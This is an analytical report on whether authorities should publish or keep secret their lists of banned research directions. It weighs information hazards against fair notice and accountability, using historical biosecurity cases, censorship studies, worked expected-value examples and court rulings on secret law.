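# Secret and published lists of banned research: giving fair notice without spreading dangerous ideas

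## What a list of banned research is and why publishing it can be dangerous

A list of banned research is a set of research directions that an authority forbids the people under it to pursue. The authority may be a funding agency, a state, a group of states under a treaty or, so far only in theory, a body with power over the whole world. In this report, an enforcer is an authority that can stop or punish the forbidden work, and an entry is a single research direction on its list.

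Laws are normally published so that people know what is forbidden and can avoid it. But a state seeking a weapon, or a person who wants to kill many people, can use a published list of dangerous research as expert advice on where to look. An enforcer can prevent this by keeping the list secret, but then honest researchers cannot find out what to avoid, and nobody outside can judge whether the enforcer uses its power well.

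### Who bans research, and why before any harm

Bans on research are exceptions to a strong presumption of freedom. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) notes that Germany's constitution protects freedom of research, and that the US government decided in 1985 to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible.

An enforcer that does make an exception can do so in several ways. A funder can refuse to pay, which leaves the work legal for anyone with other money. US agencies must now refuse to fund several kinds of dangerous biology. The virologist Wain-Hobson notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that these include creating mirror organisms, microbes that so far exist only in theory. A state can go further and classify results, demand an export licence before a scientist shares them abroad, or make the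 work a crime. States can also bind one another by treaty. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, they have promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and one proposed treaty would require them to ban some lines of AI research.

No mirror organism has harmed anyone yet. The best-known argument for acting this early is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, and that drawing it will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless states first become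 far better at policing and cooperation. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade.

If that is right, a ban that follows the harm comes too late, because the knowledge remains after the disaster. Bostrom adds that states need years to negotiate an agreement and set up the means to carry it out, while the time between seeing a danger clearly and needing protection from it could be very short. It could even be negative, if the people who understand the danger cannot explain it widely without spreading it. An enforcer that waits for public agreement about a specific hazard may therefore have to publicise the hazard to get that agreement.

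The same argument leads to the idea of a global enforcer, because one country's ban achieves little if scientists elsewhere carry on. Bostrom concludes that general protection would require both policing that can stop individuals and global governance that can stop states. The global body would only need to suppress activities that a very large majority of people strongly disapprove of and settle conflicts that would be devastating if left unresolved. He warns that a world government taken over by a harmful ideology might permanently end political progress, and he concedes that a single superpower imposing its own scheme on everyone else would in theory satisfy his argument. He does not say whether the world should build such an institution.

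He also has little faith in research bans in general. He thinks stopping all technology is hopeless, but that it can make sense to forgo "particularly perilous directions of advancement". Even a delay is useful, because it gives protective technologies time to arrive first.

The economist Robin Hanson, in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, because he has yet to see a data series showing it. He also worries that policy designed for unlikely extremes will go wrong, as law designed for extreme cases does. The complaint about data is fair, and Bostrom calls the truth of his hypothesis an open question. But it is a stronger objection to a permanent global enforcer than to any one entry on a list of banned research, because the case for each entry rests on evidence about that line of research, whatever the general trend.

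That evidence is often poor, because an enforcer that bans early must judge experiments nobody has run. Lewis and colleagues want decisions made before the work starts where possible, but they accept that many hazards are unexpected, and they see no clear line between biological knowledge that could only do harm and knowledge that is safe to share. Scientists disagree even with hindsight. In 2001, an Australian team trying to control mouse populations published a result about mousepox, a relative of smallpox, that alarmed biosecurity specialists. Another group at the same institution thought the team could have predicted the result and so should never have tried the experiment.

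### What readers can learn from an entry

Bostrom's thought experiment is useful here because its physics is false. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine", then went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb turned out to need kilograms of material that is very hard to make, but Bostrom supposes that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. In that case, few colleagues would agree to stop publishing unless Szilard explained the danger, and explaining it would spread it.

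Suppose that the US government had taken Szilard's side and printed a list with this discovery on it. Depending on the wording, readers could learn up to four things:

1. That the direction exists. Something in nuclear physics is worth forbidding.
2. That experts think it would work. After Rutherford's speech this would have been news in itself.
3. Why it is dangerous. One person without a laboratory could destroy a city.
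4. How to do it, with the glass, the metal and the battery.

No sensible enforcer would publish the methods of banned research, but it is hard to reveal that a research direction exists without also suggesting that it is feasible. Even if the enforcer withholds its reasons, listing a direction almost inevitably implies that its advisers take it seriously. Readers can infer less from an entry if everyone knows that the enforcer bans research on slight suspicion, since the entry may then mean only that somebody was being careful.

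Keeping the reasons secret may also fail. In the thought experiment, Washington bans nuclear physics outside secure government facilities and cannot explain why. Students and staff shut out of their field speculate about the secret, and some guess right. A few of those want to impress their colleagues with it. An opponent of the ban publishes the secret in protest, or spies take it abroad. Even without a leak, foreign physicists discover it themselves. Bostrom makes this outcome somewhat more likely by choosing a secret simple enough for a clever student to guess. Gossip would do much less harm if only a large team with rare equipment could use the secret.

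Eight years earlier, Bostrom had named the general problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. He sorts these hazards partly by what one person conveys to another, and four of his types are relevant to a list of banned research.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as where a family keeps its money and when it will be home, which a burglar could use. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable person can work out alone. For example, a burglar who learns that families on holiday leave their houses empty can profit from the idea without being given an address. An attention hazard arises when somebody singles out information that is already available, so that people notice it and act on it. *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former intelligence officer Peter Wright that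 Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A signalling hazard comes from what people infer about the person sharing the information, whatever its content. Serious academics avoid topics that attract crackpots because working on them looks flaky, so important questions can go without good researchers.

A printed method would be a data hazard. The other three things a reader can learn are idea hazards if they are new to the reader and attention hazards if they were already in the literature. Every entry also involves signalling, because readers infer from it what the enforcer and its advisers believe. The disclosure hazard is the part of the information hazard that the ban itself creates, when somebody learns what is dangerous and feasible from an entry, its reasons or its enforcement.

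Publishing a list can add to the danger even when the facts in it are well known. Bostrom points out that there are countless ways of doing harm and an adversary has to search among them, so anyone who marks out the most potent ones shortens the search. The better the enforcer is at judging which research is dangerous, therefore, the more useful its list is to an adversary.

Bostrom's paper catalogues hazards but doesn't estimate how common or serious each one is. Lewis and colleagues offer two historical cases. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan took it as a sign that they thought such weapons useful, and developed its own. Much later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. Both cases concern broad classes of weapon, which are much less specific than an entry on a list of banned research,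 and each rests on a single secondary source. Nobody can say what Japan would have done without the protocol. Still, the cases suggest that disclosure hazard is more than a theoretical concern.

Trying to keep research secret can also draw attention to it, especially when the attempt comes late. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a bird flu virus contagious among mammals. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties; the disputed cases make a pathogen more dangerous. A US advisory board then recommended against publishing his paper and a similar one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka. Influenza researchers paused such work, and officials from several governments and the World Health Organization met to discuss it. Lewis and colleagues argue that bad actors can learn from such public disputes which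 approaches experts fear most. They name no attacker who benefited from this dispute, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Fair notice and accountability

Fair notice means that people can find out, before they act, whether the enforcer forbids the act. Accountability means that people outside the enforcer can learn what it has forbidden, judge whether it was right, and make it change its decisions. A government that publishes its laws provides both, so they are easy to mistake for the same thing.

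Fair notice and accountability serve different people. A virologist needs fair notice only about work she might do, so that she doesn't lose her grant or go to prison. Citizens, legislators and courts need accountability, even for entries they will never encounter. An enforcer can provide one without the other. If it writes privately to every laboratory working near an entry, those researchers have fair notice, but the public cannot ask whether the entry prevents a catastrophe or protects a ministry from embarrassment. If a panel of judges reads the secret list every year and can strike entries from it, the enforcer is accountable, but the virologist still doesn't learn of the ban until inspectors arrive.

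Fair notice also prevents accidents. The Australian government judged it safer to let the mousepox paper appear largely because another team might otherwise run a similar experiment on a contagious virus without foreseeing the result. Unaccountable secrecy can also provoke the disclosure it was meant to prevent. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* set out to publish secrets of the hydrogen bomb, despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. The writer, Howard Morland, objected that a few designated experts could put topics off limits, which he thought let the nuclear establishment carry on as usual. Bostrom expects some opponents of a secret physics ban to reason the same way.

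### Five arrangements, and the decisions behind them

An enforcer can combine publication and secrecy in five main ways.

1. It publishes the list with its reasons, and anyone can read and dispute both.
2. It publishes the list without the reasons, so that researchers know what to avoid but cannot tell why.
3. It publishes a broad category as the public rule and keeps back the withheld detail, meaning examples, thresholds or reasons.
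4. It keeps the list secret and gives private notice, telling only the people whom an entry affects.
5. It keeps the list wholly secret, and researchers discover an entry when the enforcer stops or punishes them.

Each of these five arrangements lets the public read less than the one before, but the disclosure hazard does not necessarily fall as well. Under a wholly secret list, every refused grant and closed laboratory is a specific clue to what is banned. A broad public category may reveal less about any single direction because it covers so much harmless work, but it bans that work too. Bostrom's imaginary government chose this third arrangement when it banned nearly all of nuclear physics to hide one discovery.

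To choose among the five, an enforcer has to make several decisions in order, because later ones depend on earlier ones. For each entry, it first has to estimate how much publication would help a reader who wants to do harm, and weigh that against the harm of secrecy to researchers who cannot plan and a public that cannot object. Only then can it decide how specific to make the public rule. Some people will need the details it withholds, so it must decide who gets private notice and on what terms. Other researchers will still want to know whether they may go ahead. The enforcer needs a way to offer them pre-clearance, a ruling on a given project before work starts, without letting them piece the list together from its replies. It also has to accept review by someone who can see what the public cannot. Finally, it has to decide when to name a hazard it has kept secret, since a leak or a rediscovery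 can make the secrecy useless while it continues to burden researchers.

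## Estimating what a published entry would give away

### The case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that an enforcer can never take back a published entry. This holds even when nobody knows how dangerous the entry is. The enforcer can keep the entry secret while it studies the hazard, and publish it later if the worry turns out to be groundless.

Criminals and terrorists, most of whom are not especially clever, may pick up from someone else a dangerous idea that looks obvious to an expert. A reading guide on information hazards from Nonlinear, an organisation that incubates projects meant to benefit the long-term future, includes this among its answers to the common argument that anyone able to use such an idea would have thought of it anyway. People had long been able to poison capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, but according to the guide, which gives no figures, they began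 doing so all at once when the idea got publicity. In other cases, having the idea may be harder than carrying it out.

Experts probably also have a greater number of dangerous ideas than attackers do, so a list they wrote would probably include some that attackers had not reached on their own. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in *Bioinfohazards*, reason that biosecurity researchers outnumber would-be bioterrorists and are often better educated or more creative.

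Few people have an honest need to see any one entry. Perhaps a few dozen laboratories might do the banned work without realising the danger, and the enforcer may be able to warn them privately. Publishing the entry would also show it to everyone else, and a single reader who misused it could cause harm.

This is a good case for secrecy in general, but it is weaker for some entries. Some banned research directions are already well known, and others are useless to anyone without a national laboratory.

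### Testing the case on one entry

Lewis and colleagues recommend that scientists handling hazardous biological information try to anticipate the hazard before they do the work, consider how much the information would help good and bad actors, and then disclose it in whatever way puts the bad actors at the greatest disadvantage. They had research results in mind, whereas a published entry only names a direction of research, but an enforcer can reason in the same way.

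*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of reasoning into two questionnaires for the Meselson Center, a biosecurity group at the US research institute RAND. A project's leader fills in the first, which takes about half an hour, before the Center approves the work. The leader first judges whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type or make an existing one worse. If the answer is "yes" or "maybe", the leader describes the information, the harm it might do, who could do that harm and how bad it would be, then proposes ways to reduce the risk and sets out the benefits, including any unrelated to the hazard. The second questionnaire covers the same ground in more detail once the project is under way.

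For an entry on a list of banned research, these questions come down to four.

**Who would read it?** Lewis and colleagues point out that scientists can partly protect hazardous information by using jargon, or by not drawing attention to a misuse that a reader could infer. An official list loses much of this protection because lawyers and university administrators have to understand it, so journalists and criminals can too.

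The danger of publishing an entry depends partly on who could act on it. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, while one person can exploit a flaw in banking software. Biology lies somewhere between, and the obstacles include money, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists seldom write down. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the same information can be dangerous if a rogue state has it but harmless if a bioterrorist does.

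The enforcer also has to think about people who mean no harm. In 1997 a rabbit disease began to spread in New Zealand after the government had refused to approve it for pest control. The authorities believe farmers smuggled it in and released it. Crawford and colleagues use the case to show that one person or group can defeat a ban by acting alone. Australia was already using the disease, so the farmers didn't learn of it from the refusal. The case is therefore evidence of weak enforcement more than of disclosure hazard.

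A published entry gives away less if adversaries would have found the hazard anyway. If the enforcer expects only a few sophisticated adversaries, it can publish a hazard that is easy to discover, because they either know of it already or soon will. If it expects many unsophisticated ones, Lewis and colleagues warn that publishing even an easy idea may help them past an obstacle that would have stopped them. Nonlinear's guide suggests considering how much specialist knowledge the idea requires, how counterintuitive it is and what incentives others have to find it. Experts are likely to overestimate how easily others would find an idea, because what is familiar to them can seem familiar to everybody.

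The danger of publishing an entry also depends on what else is still unknown. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to reveal, and any piece is less hazardous while many others are missing. But the missing pieces may become available later. If a laboratory technique is about to become much cheaper, an entry that is harmless this year may not be harmless in five years, and the enforcer will not be able to withdraw it.

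**Do honest or malicious readers gain more?** An honest reader can gain a great deal. Crawford and colleagues describe a graduate student who mentioned in 1972 that her laboratory might do an experiment involving a tumour virus. The laboratory had not fully thought through the danger until another scientist pointed it out to her supervisor. A one-line entry would have given the same warning. The public can also gain if an entry leads somebody to pay for a vaccine or a drug.

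Atanda and colleagues also turn the answers into scores. The project leader rates likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5, averages the ratings and looks up the result in a five-by-five matrix. A project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 falls into the intermediate group, so the Center should go ahead but publish the results without the methods or sensitive data. The Center should not do research that falls into the most serious group.

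An enforcer should use the questions but not the matrix. Atanda and colleagues warn that the matrix treats probabilities of 0.01% and 1% alike, though the second is a hundred times as large. Most of the probabilities that matter for an entry are small, so the matrix works worst where an enforcer would need it. Atanda and colleagues refined the questions in a tabletop exercise and tried them on RAND projects, but they don't report testing whether a high score predicts misuse, which would be very hard to do.

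### Do warnings attract attackers?

The best evidence that public warnings can alert people to a weapon is a letter from Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, to Muhammad Atef, the head of its military committee. On 15 April 1999, Zawahiri wrote to Atef about a book he was reading on chemical and biological weapons. He said that although these weapons were extremely dangerous, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with frequent warnings about how easily people could make them from common materials.

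The journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul in 2001 and later quoted the memo in the *Atlantic*. His newspaper, the *Wall Street Journal*, said US officials had confirmed that the files were authentic, according to the Fox News report *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*. Pita and Gunaratna reprint a long extract in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Leitenberg (2005) quotes the key sentence in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* and explains in brackets that "them" means biological weapons. The longer extract is less clear, because al-Zawahiri mentions germ attacks but one of the books he recommends is about chemical warfare. The programme that he and Atef started the next month covered both kinds of weapon.

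Leitenberg connects the remark to a November 1997 television appearance by William Cohen, the US defence secretary. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Leitenberg considers the claim greatly exaggerated. Pita and Gunaratna say only that Cohen may have been the source of the remark.

Al-Qaeda's interest has other explanations. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dated it to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Harmouch (2026) attributes the programme to a long-standing ambition to acquire weapons of mass destruction, which Osama bin Laden called a religious duty. Pita and Gunaratna note that the organisation already had a committee for such weapons in the first half of the 1990s.

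These explanations are compatible with the memo, since a group can want terrible weapons for years and still need somebody to suggest which ones. Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to credit his enemies with the idea. The memo is therefore good evidence that public alarm helped direct a group that already wanted to kill many people, but weak evidence that alarm creates such groups. It also suggests that keeping a published entry vague may not make it safe, because the warnings al-Zawahiri described were about a whole class of weapons, not a specific experiment.

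Some writers claim more about the episode than the documents support. Atanda and colleagues date the programme to 2001 and say that al-Zawahiri replicated methods from scientific journals, but in the memo he only lists articles and suggests that Atef find someone to obtain them.

The two best-known disputes over publishing dangerous biology are less useful as evidence of attraction. In the first, the Australian team's modified mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one, and biosecurity specialists feared that somebody could alter smallpox in the same way. Some critics thought such information could only endanger society. Others thought the paper had helped by showing that a vaccine might not be enough, which prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

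Lewis and colleagues do not report any attacker using the mousepox paper. Smallpox no longer circulates, so very few readers could have obtained the virus they would need. The worst case was still a threat to civilisation, so Lewis and colleagues would demand a better justification for disclosure here than for botulinum toxin H, a reported new toxin whose discoverers withheld its genetic sequence. The mousepox case best supports the need to warn honest laboratories, since there were stories of other researchers destroying their virus stocks after an alarming result.

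In the bird flu dispute of 2011–12, opponents of publication feared that the details would make it much easier to create a dangerous strain. Supporters answered that health officials needed the details to recognise such a strain if one arose naturally. The US advisory board objected to publishing key details from the two papers, then reversed its position in 2012. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as a threat alongside human attackers, because withholding details that could help attackers also makes natural outbreaks harder to spot.

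Removing details might have kept the method from some readers, but Fouchier's conference talk had already made the idea public. The board's reversal also suggests that estimates like these can be unreliable, since its specialists could read the manuscripts and still reached two opposite answers. An enforcer that bans an experiment nobody has done will have less information than they had.

Censorship research offers a measured effect, which the biological cases lack. In September 2014 China suddenly blocked Instagram. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) used records of millions of actions by Chinese social media users before and after the block. More people began to evade the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites, and their tools also gave them access to information the state had censored for much longer. ChinaFile's *They Can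 Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reported that on 30 September four of the country's fifty most popular free apps were VPNs, programs that get around such blocks.

Hobbs and Roberts studied people who had lost something they used every day, and habit explains much of what they did, so their result doesn't measure how attractive a ban is. A ban on an experiment that nobody has yet tried takes nothing away from anyone. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) later found a similar effect during the pandemic, when the crisis made people follow the news more closely. The effect also requires a low risk of punishment, according to a research note from the Open Technology Fund. An enforcer that can close laboratories would presumably impose harsher punishments than people face for evading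 a website block.

The Instagram study is more relevant to an enforcer that shuts down an active field. Scientists would lose their daily work, and some would try to continue it elsewhere, where they might come across other things the enforcer wanted to hide. A list of research that nobody has started is less likely to have this effect.

Famous stories of censorship that backfired are even less help in estimating how often censorship backfires. Nonlinear's guide cites an author who noticed that most articles about the effect recycle the same ten or so examples. Nobody hears about attempts that succeed, so nobody knows what share fail. The evidence on attackers has a similar gap. The al-Qaeda memo survives because someone took the computer from an office in Kabul, and nobody knows how many other groups heard the same warnings and ignored them, or acted on them without writing it down.

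### Interest is not capability

Sceptics can accept everything in the memo and still doubt that it matters. According to Leitenberg, the initial programme had a budget of a few thousand dollars at most, and after several months al-Zawahiri called it "wasted effort and money". Al-Qaeda then relied on a Pakistani microbiologist who could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax or a vaccine, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and the American invasion in 2001 ended the work in Afghanistan.

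Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and spent four years trying to produce and spread two biological agents, but it also failed. Its anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines. In both cases, knowing that such weapons were possible left nearly all of the work to do.

This is a strong reply, but it rests on only two cases, and the facts of one are disputed. In 2005 a US presidential commission concluded that al-Qaeda's biological programme had been more advanced than intelligence analysts had thought. It cited reports that the group had isolated cultures of an unnamed agent, but admitted that their reliability was uncertain. Leitenberg doubts that the reports add much to the captured documents. He also points out that whoever posted anthrax to American targets in the autumn of 2001 had material of professional quality.

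The sceptics' reply therefore works best against the fear that an amateur will read the list and become dangerous, because amateurs can do the least with the idea, even though they need it most. A large state programme can do the most with it, but has the least need to be told because its own scientists can work out what the enforcer's advisers worked out. The readers to worry about are those in between, who have the skill and equipment to act but have not yet thought of this particular direction, such as a trained scientist with a grievance or a small national programme in search of a project.

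### A worked example

An enforcer can use these judgements even if it can't attach a reliable number to each. Suppose, using invented figures, that it is considering a ban on an experiment that 40 laboratories might try without knowing the danger. If each laboratory has a 1 in 2,000 risk of causing a serious accident, the expected number of accidents is 40 ÷ 2,000, or 0.02. Five other groups could attempt an attack if they had the idea, and each attempt would have a 2% chance of success. The example counts an accident and an attack as equal harms.

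A specific entry prevents 90% of the accidents, because laboratories know exactly what to avoid. It also gives each of the five groups a probability *p* of attempting an attack that it otherwise would not have attempted. The expected number of extra attacks is 5 × *p* × 0.02, or 0.1*p*. A vague category prevents only 60% of the accidents, because some laboratories don't realise that it covers them, but it gives each group only a 2% probability of attempting such an attack. A secret entry that no laboratory hears about prevents no accidents and prompts no attacks.

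| Choice | Accidents prevented | Attacks added | Net harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific entry | 0.018 | 0.1*p* | 0.018 − 0.1*p* |
| Vague category | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Secret entry, no notice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The specific entry is better than the vague category if 0.018 − 0.1*p* is more than 0.010, that is, if *p* is below 8%. Between 8% and 18%, it is worse than the vague category but still better than secrecy. Above 18%, it is worse than secrecy too.

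If the sceptics are right about capability, these thresholds are much too cautious. If attempts succeed only 0.2% of the time instead of 2%, the specific entry remains the better choice until *p* reaches 62%, so the enforcer could publish it even if it expected the entry to interest half of the groups.

The assumption of equal harms shifts the result in the other direction. An attacker can choose the time and place and release the agent in several cities at once, although an accident with a contagious virus could be as bad as any attack. If a successful attack is ten times as harmful as an accident, the vague category does more harm than good, because it prevents 0.012 accidents but adds attacks equivalent to 0.020 accidents. The specific entry is better than secrecy only if *p* is below 1.8%, which would make it less attractive to attackers than the vague category. In practice, the enforcer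 should then publish neither and see whether it can warn the 40 laboratories privately.

An enforcer can estimate some of the inputs. It can count laboratories from grants and publications, although it will miss some private ones. It can show draft wordings to scientists and ask which experiments they think each wording forbids, which would give it a rough idea of the difference between 90% and 60%. Accident records from similar work are only a rough guide to the risk in each laboratory, since nobody has run the experiment in question.

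Nobody can measure *p*, because the enforcer would have to know what hidden groups read, what they did as a result and what they would have done otherwise. The 2% for the vague category is just as uncertain, and it may be too low if al-Zawahiri's account is typical. Intelligence agencies can try to estimate the number of capable groups and their chance of success, but American officials still disagreed about how far al-Qaeda had got years after the invasion of Afghanistan. How much worse an attack is than an accident depends partly on values.

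However, an enforcer only needs good reason to believe that *p* is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. It could reasonably judge that an entry would draw in fewer than 8% of capable groups if specialists have discussed the research direction openly for years and the work requires rare equipment. It couldn't assume this about a new idea that a small team could carry out. Lewis and colleagues advise caution when the degree of hazard is uncertain, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it. But that advice applies to accidents too, and an enforcer that withholds an entry because it can't estimate *p* leaves 40 laboratories unwarned.

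## Counting what secrecy costs researchers and the public

The worked example covered only accidents and attacks, but secrecy also does harm that isn't physical. An enforcer can close a laboratory over work that its staff reasonably believed was lawful. Other scientists may drop harmless projects for fear of the same treatment. A mistaken entry can also stay on the list for years because only the enforcer knows it is there.

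### Why unpublished rules fail as rules

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the classic argument for publishing laws in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He imagined a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, one of which is keeping his rules secret from the people who must obey them. Fuller thought of law as a way of guiding conduct by rules, and a rule can't guide people who can't read it. They comply only by luck, and those who break the rule find out too late to avoid it.

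Hardly anyone reads the law, but Fuller thought it worth publishing even if only one person in a hundred looks up the laws that apply to his trade, because the others follow the example of people who know the rules. Similarly, few virologists would study a list of banned experiments, but their university's safety officer would, and they would ask her. Fuller also pointed out that the public can't criticise laws it has not seen, or notice when officials disregard them.

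Fuller did allow for some secrecy. *The Many Faces of Secrecy*, an essay on his argument, notes that his example was secret research into a new military weapon. A law that funds such research requires nothing of ordinary citizens, so they cannot break it by accident. The essay interprets Fuller as accepting secrecy even for these laws only in something close to an emergency, and suggests that he may have been thinking of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A list of banned research falls outside this exception because its purpose is to change what scientists do.

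Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, points to secret rules, directives and legal interpretations that have governed American surveillance, terrorist watch lists and targeted killings. The legal scholar Dakota Rudesill concludes that such documents most likely have the force of law. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *On Secret Law* (2016), he argues that if law consists of rules that people must obey, somebody has to share it with both the officials who administer and oversee it and the people subject to it.

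In *The Rule of Law and Equality*, Gowder argues that officials may use force against people only under laws available to those people, but that legislators need not give reasons for enacting a general law. On his view, an enforcer could publish its list without giving reasons, but it could not close a laboratory under an entry that the staff could not read.

### Three court cases

On 25 September 2005, Gottfried Heinrich tried to take tennis racquets through security at Vienna airport. Officials turned him back, and when he boarded with the racquets anyway, they told him to leave the plane. The EU's published general list of articles banned from aircraft cabins included "baseball clubs or similar instruments" but not racquets. The Austrian authorities said that racquets appeared in an annex to a later regulation, which the European Commission had kept secret.

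Heinrich could not have learned this by being careful. In January 2004 the Commission had issued a press release listing banned articles in detail, but tennis racquets were not on the list, according to the European Foundation (2008), a Eurosceptic think tank. Eleanor Sharpston, the Advocate General who advised the court, pointed out that if the law required the Commission to keep the list secret, the Commission had broken the law by issuing the press release. The secret text also kept changing. The Commission later recorded that it had amended the regulation 14 times, so even a passenger with a leaked copy might have had an outdated one.

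The European Court of Justice held in *Gottfried Heinrich* (2009) that the unpublished annex could not impose obligations on individuals, because the EU treaty required regulations to be published before they took effect. The judges also relied on legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to find out exactly what their obligations are. They added that people cannot ask a court whether a national measure applies an EU rule correctly unless they can see that rule.

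EU law permitted some secrecy about aviation security. The Commission could withhold performance tests for equipment, sensitive procedures and the criteria for exemptions from security measures. At the hearing, it conceded that a list of banned articles fit none of these categories. Austria, Poland and the United Kingdom asked the judges, if they struck the regulation down, to keep the annex in force until the Commission could replace it. The judges refused, noting that the published rules already gave national authorities enough information to protect flights. They did not decide whether the EU may ever keep a regulation unpublished when it places no duties on individuals.

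On 4 July 2002, John Gilmore set out for Washington to protest against the rule that airline passengers must identify themselves. He refused to show identification at Oakland airport and then at San Francisco. Staff at both airports told him he could fly without it if he accepted a more thorough search. He refused the search, left, and sued the government.

Nobody would show him the rule. A United Airlines security employee told him it was in government security directives, which the employee was not allowed to disclose. The directives differed by airport, and officials revised them as often as weekly.

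The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, read the directive in private, without Gilmore or his lawyers, and ruled against him. Judge Richard Paez gave two main reasons in *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006). The directive carried no criminal penalty and only kept him off the plane. And although he had never seen the text, he had actual notice because airline employees had told him how to comply. The judges also found that the directive gave staff clear standards, and they saw little danger of arbitrary treatment because it applied to every passenger.

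The explanations Gilmore heard at the airports were less reliable than this suggests. One Southwest employee called the requirement a government law, while a supervisor called it airline policy. A United agent said he could not avoid it, before a colleague offered him the search. When Gilmore appealed to the Supreme Court, his lawyers pointed out that in March 2006 the government's own website had told passengers they "must" present photo identification. The government replied in *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (Clement, Keisler and colleagues, 2006) that the website now mentioned additional screening instead. Without seeing the directive, passengers could not tell which version was right.

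Alexander Nikitin was a retired Russian naval captain who had inspected the safety of military nuclear reactors. In 1995 he helped the Norwegian environmental organisation Bellona write a report on radioactive pollution from Russia's Northern Fleet. Prosecutors charged him with treason, accusing him of copying details of submarine accidents from secret books at a naval academy and passing them to Bellona.

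Agents of the FSB, the Russian security service, arrested Nikitin on 6 February 1996. They jailed him for ten months according to Bellona, or nearly two years according to Amnesty International, which counted eight successive indictments. The charges rested on government decrees. Shortly before the trial, Human Rights Watch (1998) reported that the authorities had never published these decrees, even after accusing Nikitin of violating them. The judge had to order the Defence Ministry to supply copies. Human Rights Watch noted that the copies would reach him only on the day the trial began, and that Nikitin and his lawyers did not know what the decrees contained.

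The St Petersburg City Court acquitted Nikitin in December 1999. Its verdict, which Bellona published in English as *Nikitin case* (2000), relied on two provisions of the 1993 constitution. One left the definition of state secrets to federal law, and the other barred the authorities from applying unpublished rules that affected citizens' rights. A federal statute named the kinds of information that officials could classify, but the president did not approve the public list meant to complete it until 30 November 1995. Nikitin had finished his work that September. The prosecution's experts had relied instead on two secret ministry decrees, one of them from 1996. The judges concluded that no citizen in his position could have worked out whether the information was secret.

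Nikitin had some warning. The books were marked secret or top secret, and on leaving the navy he had signed a promise not to disclose state secrets. Prosecutors cited the promise on appeal, but the judges answered that no lawful list of secrets had existed when he acted, according to Bellona's *Supreme Court verdict* (2000). These warnings were therefore not enough to convict him. The acquittal did not end secret rules in Russia, however. The City Court observed that presidential decrees of 1997 and 1998 had since allowed federal agencies not to publish acts that contained state secrets.

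All three cases involved unpublished rules, but the stakes and the notice differed. Gilmore missed a flight, and he had learned what to do before he tried to board. Nikitin faced prison under decrees he had no way to read. Heinrich's loss was as small as Gilmore's, but he won his case because EU law required rules to be published before they could be enforced, whereas the American judges asked whether Gilmore himself knew what was required of him.

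A funder that rejects an application under a secret entry is much like the airline that turned Gilmore away, while an enforcer that prosecutes scientists is closer to the FSB. Each court applied its own constitution or treaty, so none of these rulings would bind a treaty body or a global authority. But they indicate what an enforcer would have to defend if it had to answer to similar courts.

### Costs in the laboratory and outside it

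Honest researchers who unknowingly enter a banned area lose much more than Gilmore did. He knew about the identification rule before he set out for the airport, whereas a doctoral student might not learn that her topic is on the list until her third year, when inspectors take away her samples. Even if the enforcer does not punish her, she has lost most of a degree, her supervisor has lost a grant, and a funder has paid for work it would not have supported if it had known about the ban.

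Cautious researchers may also avoid lawful work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a field has 1,000 possible projects and everyone knows that 10 of them are on a secret list. A scientist caught doing one of the 10 loses her career, which has 30 years left to run. Any project she picks then carries an expected loss of 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 years, or nearly four months, so she should drop any project worth less than that to her. If scientists drop 100 of the 1,000 without knowing which are banned, they will on average give up 99 lawful projects and one banned one. If the list had been published with a specific entry for each banned project, they could have dropped only those 10.

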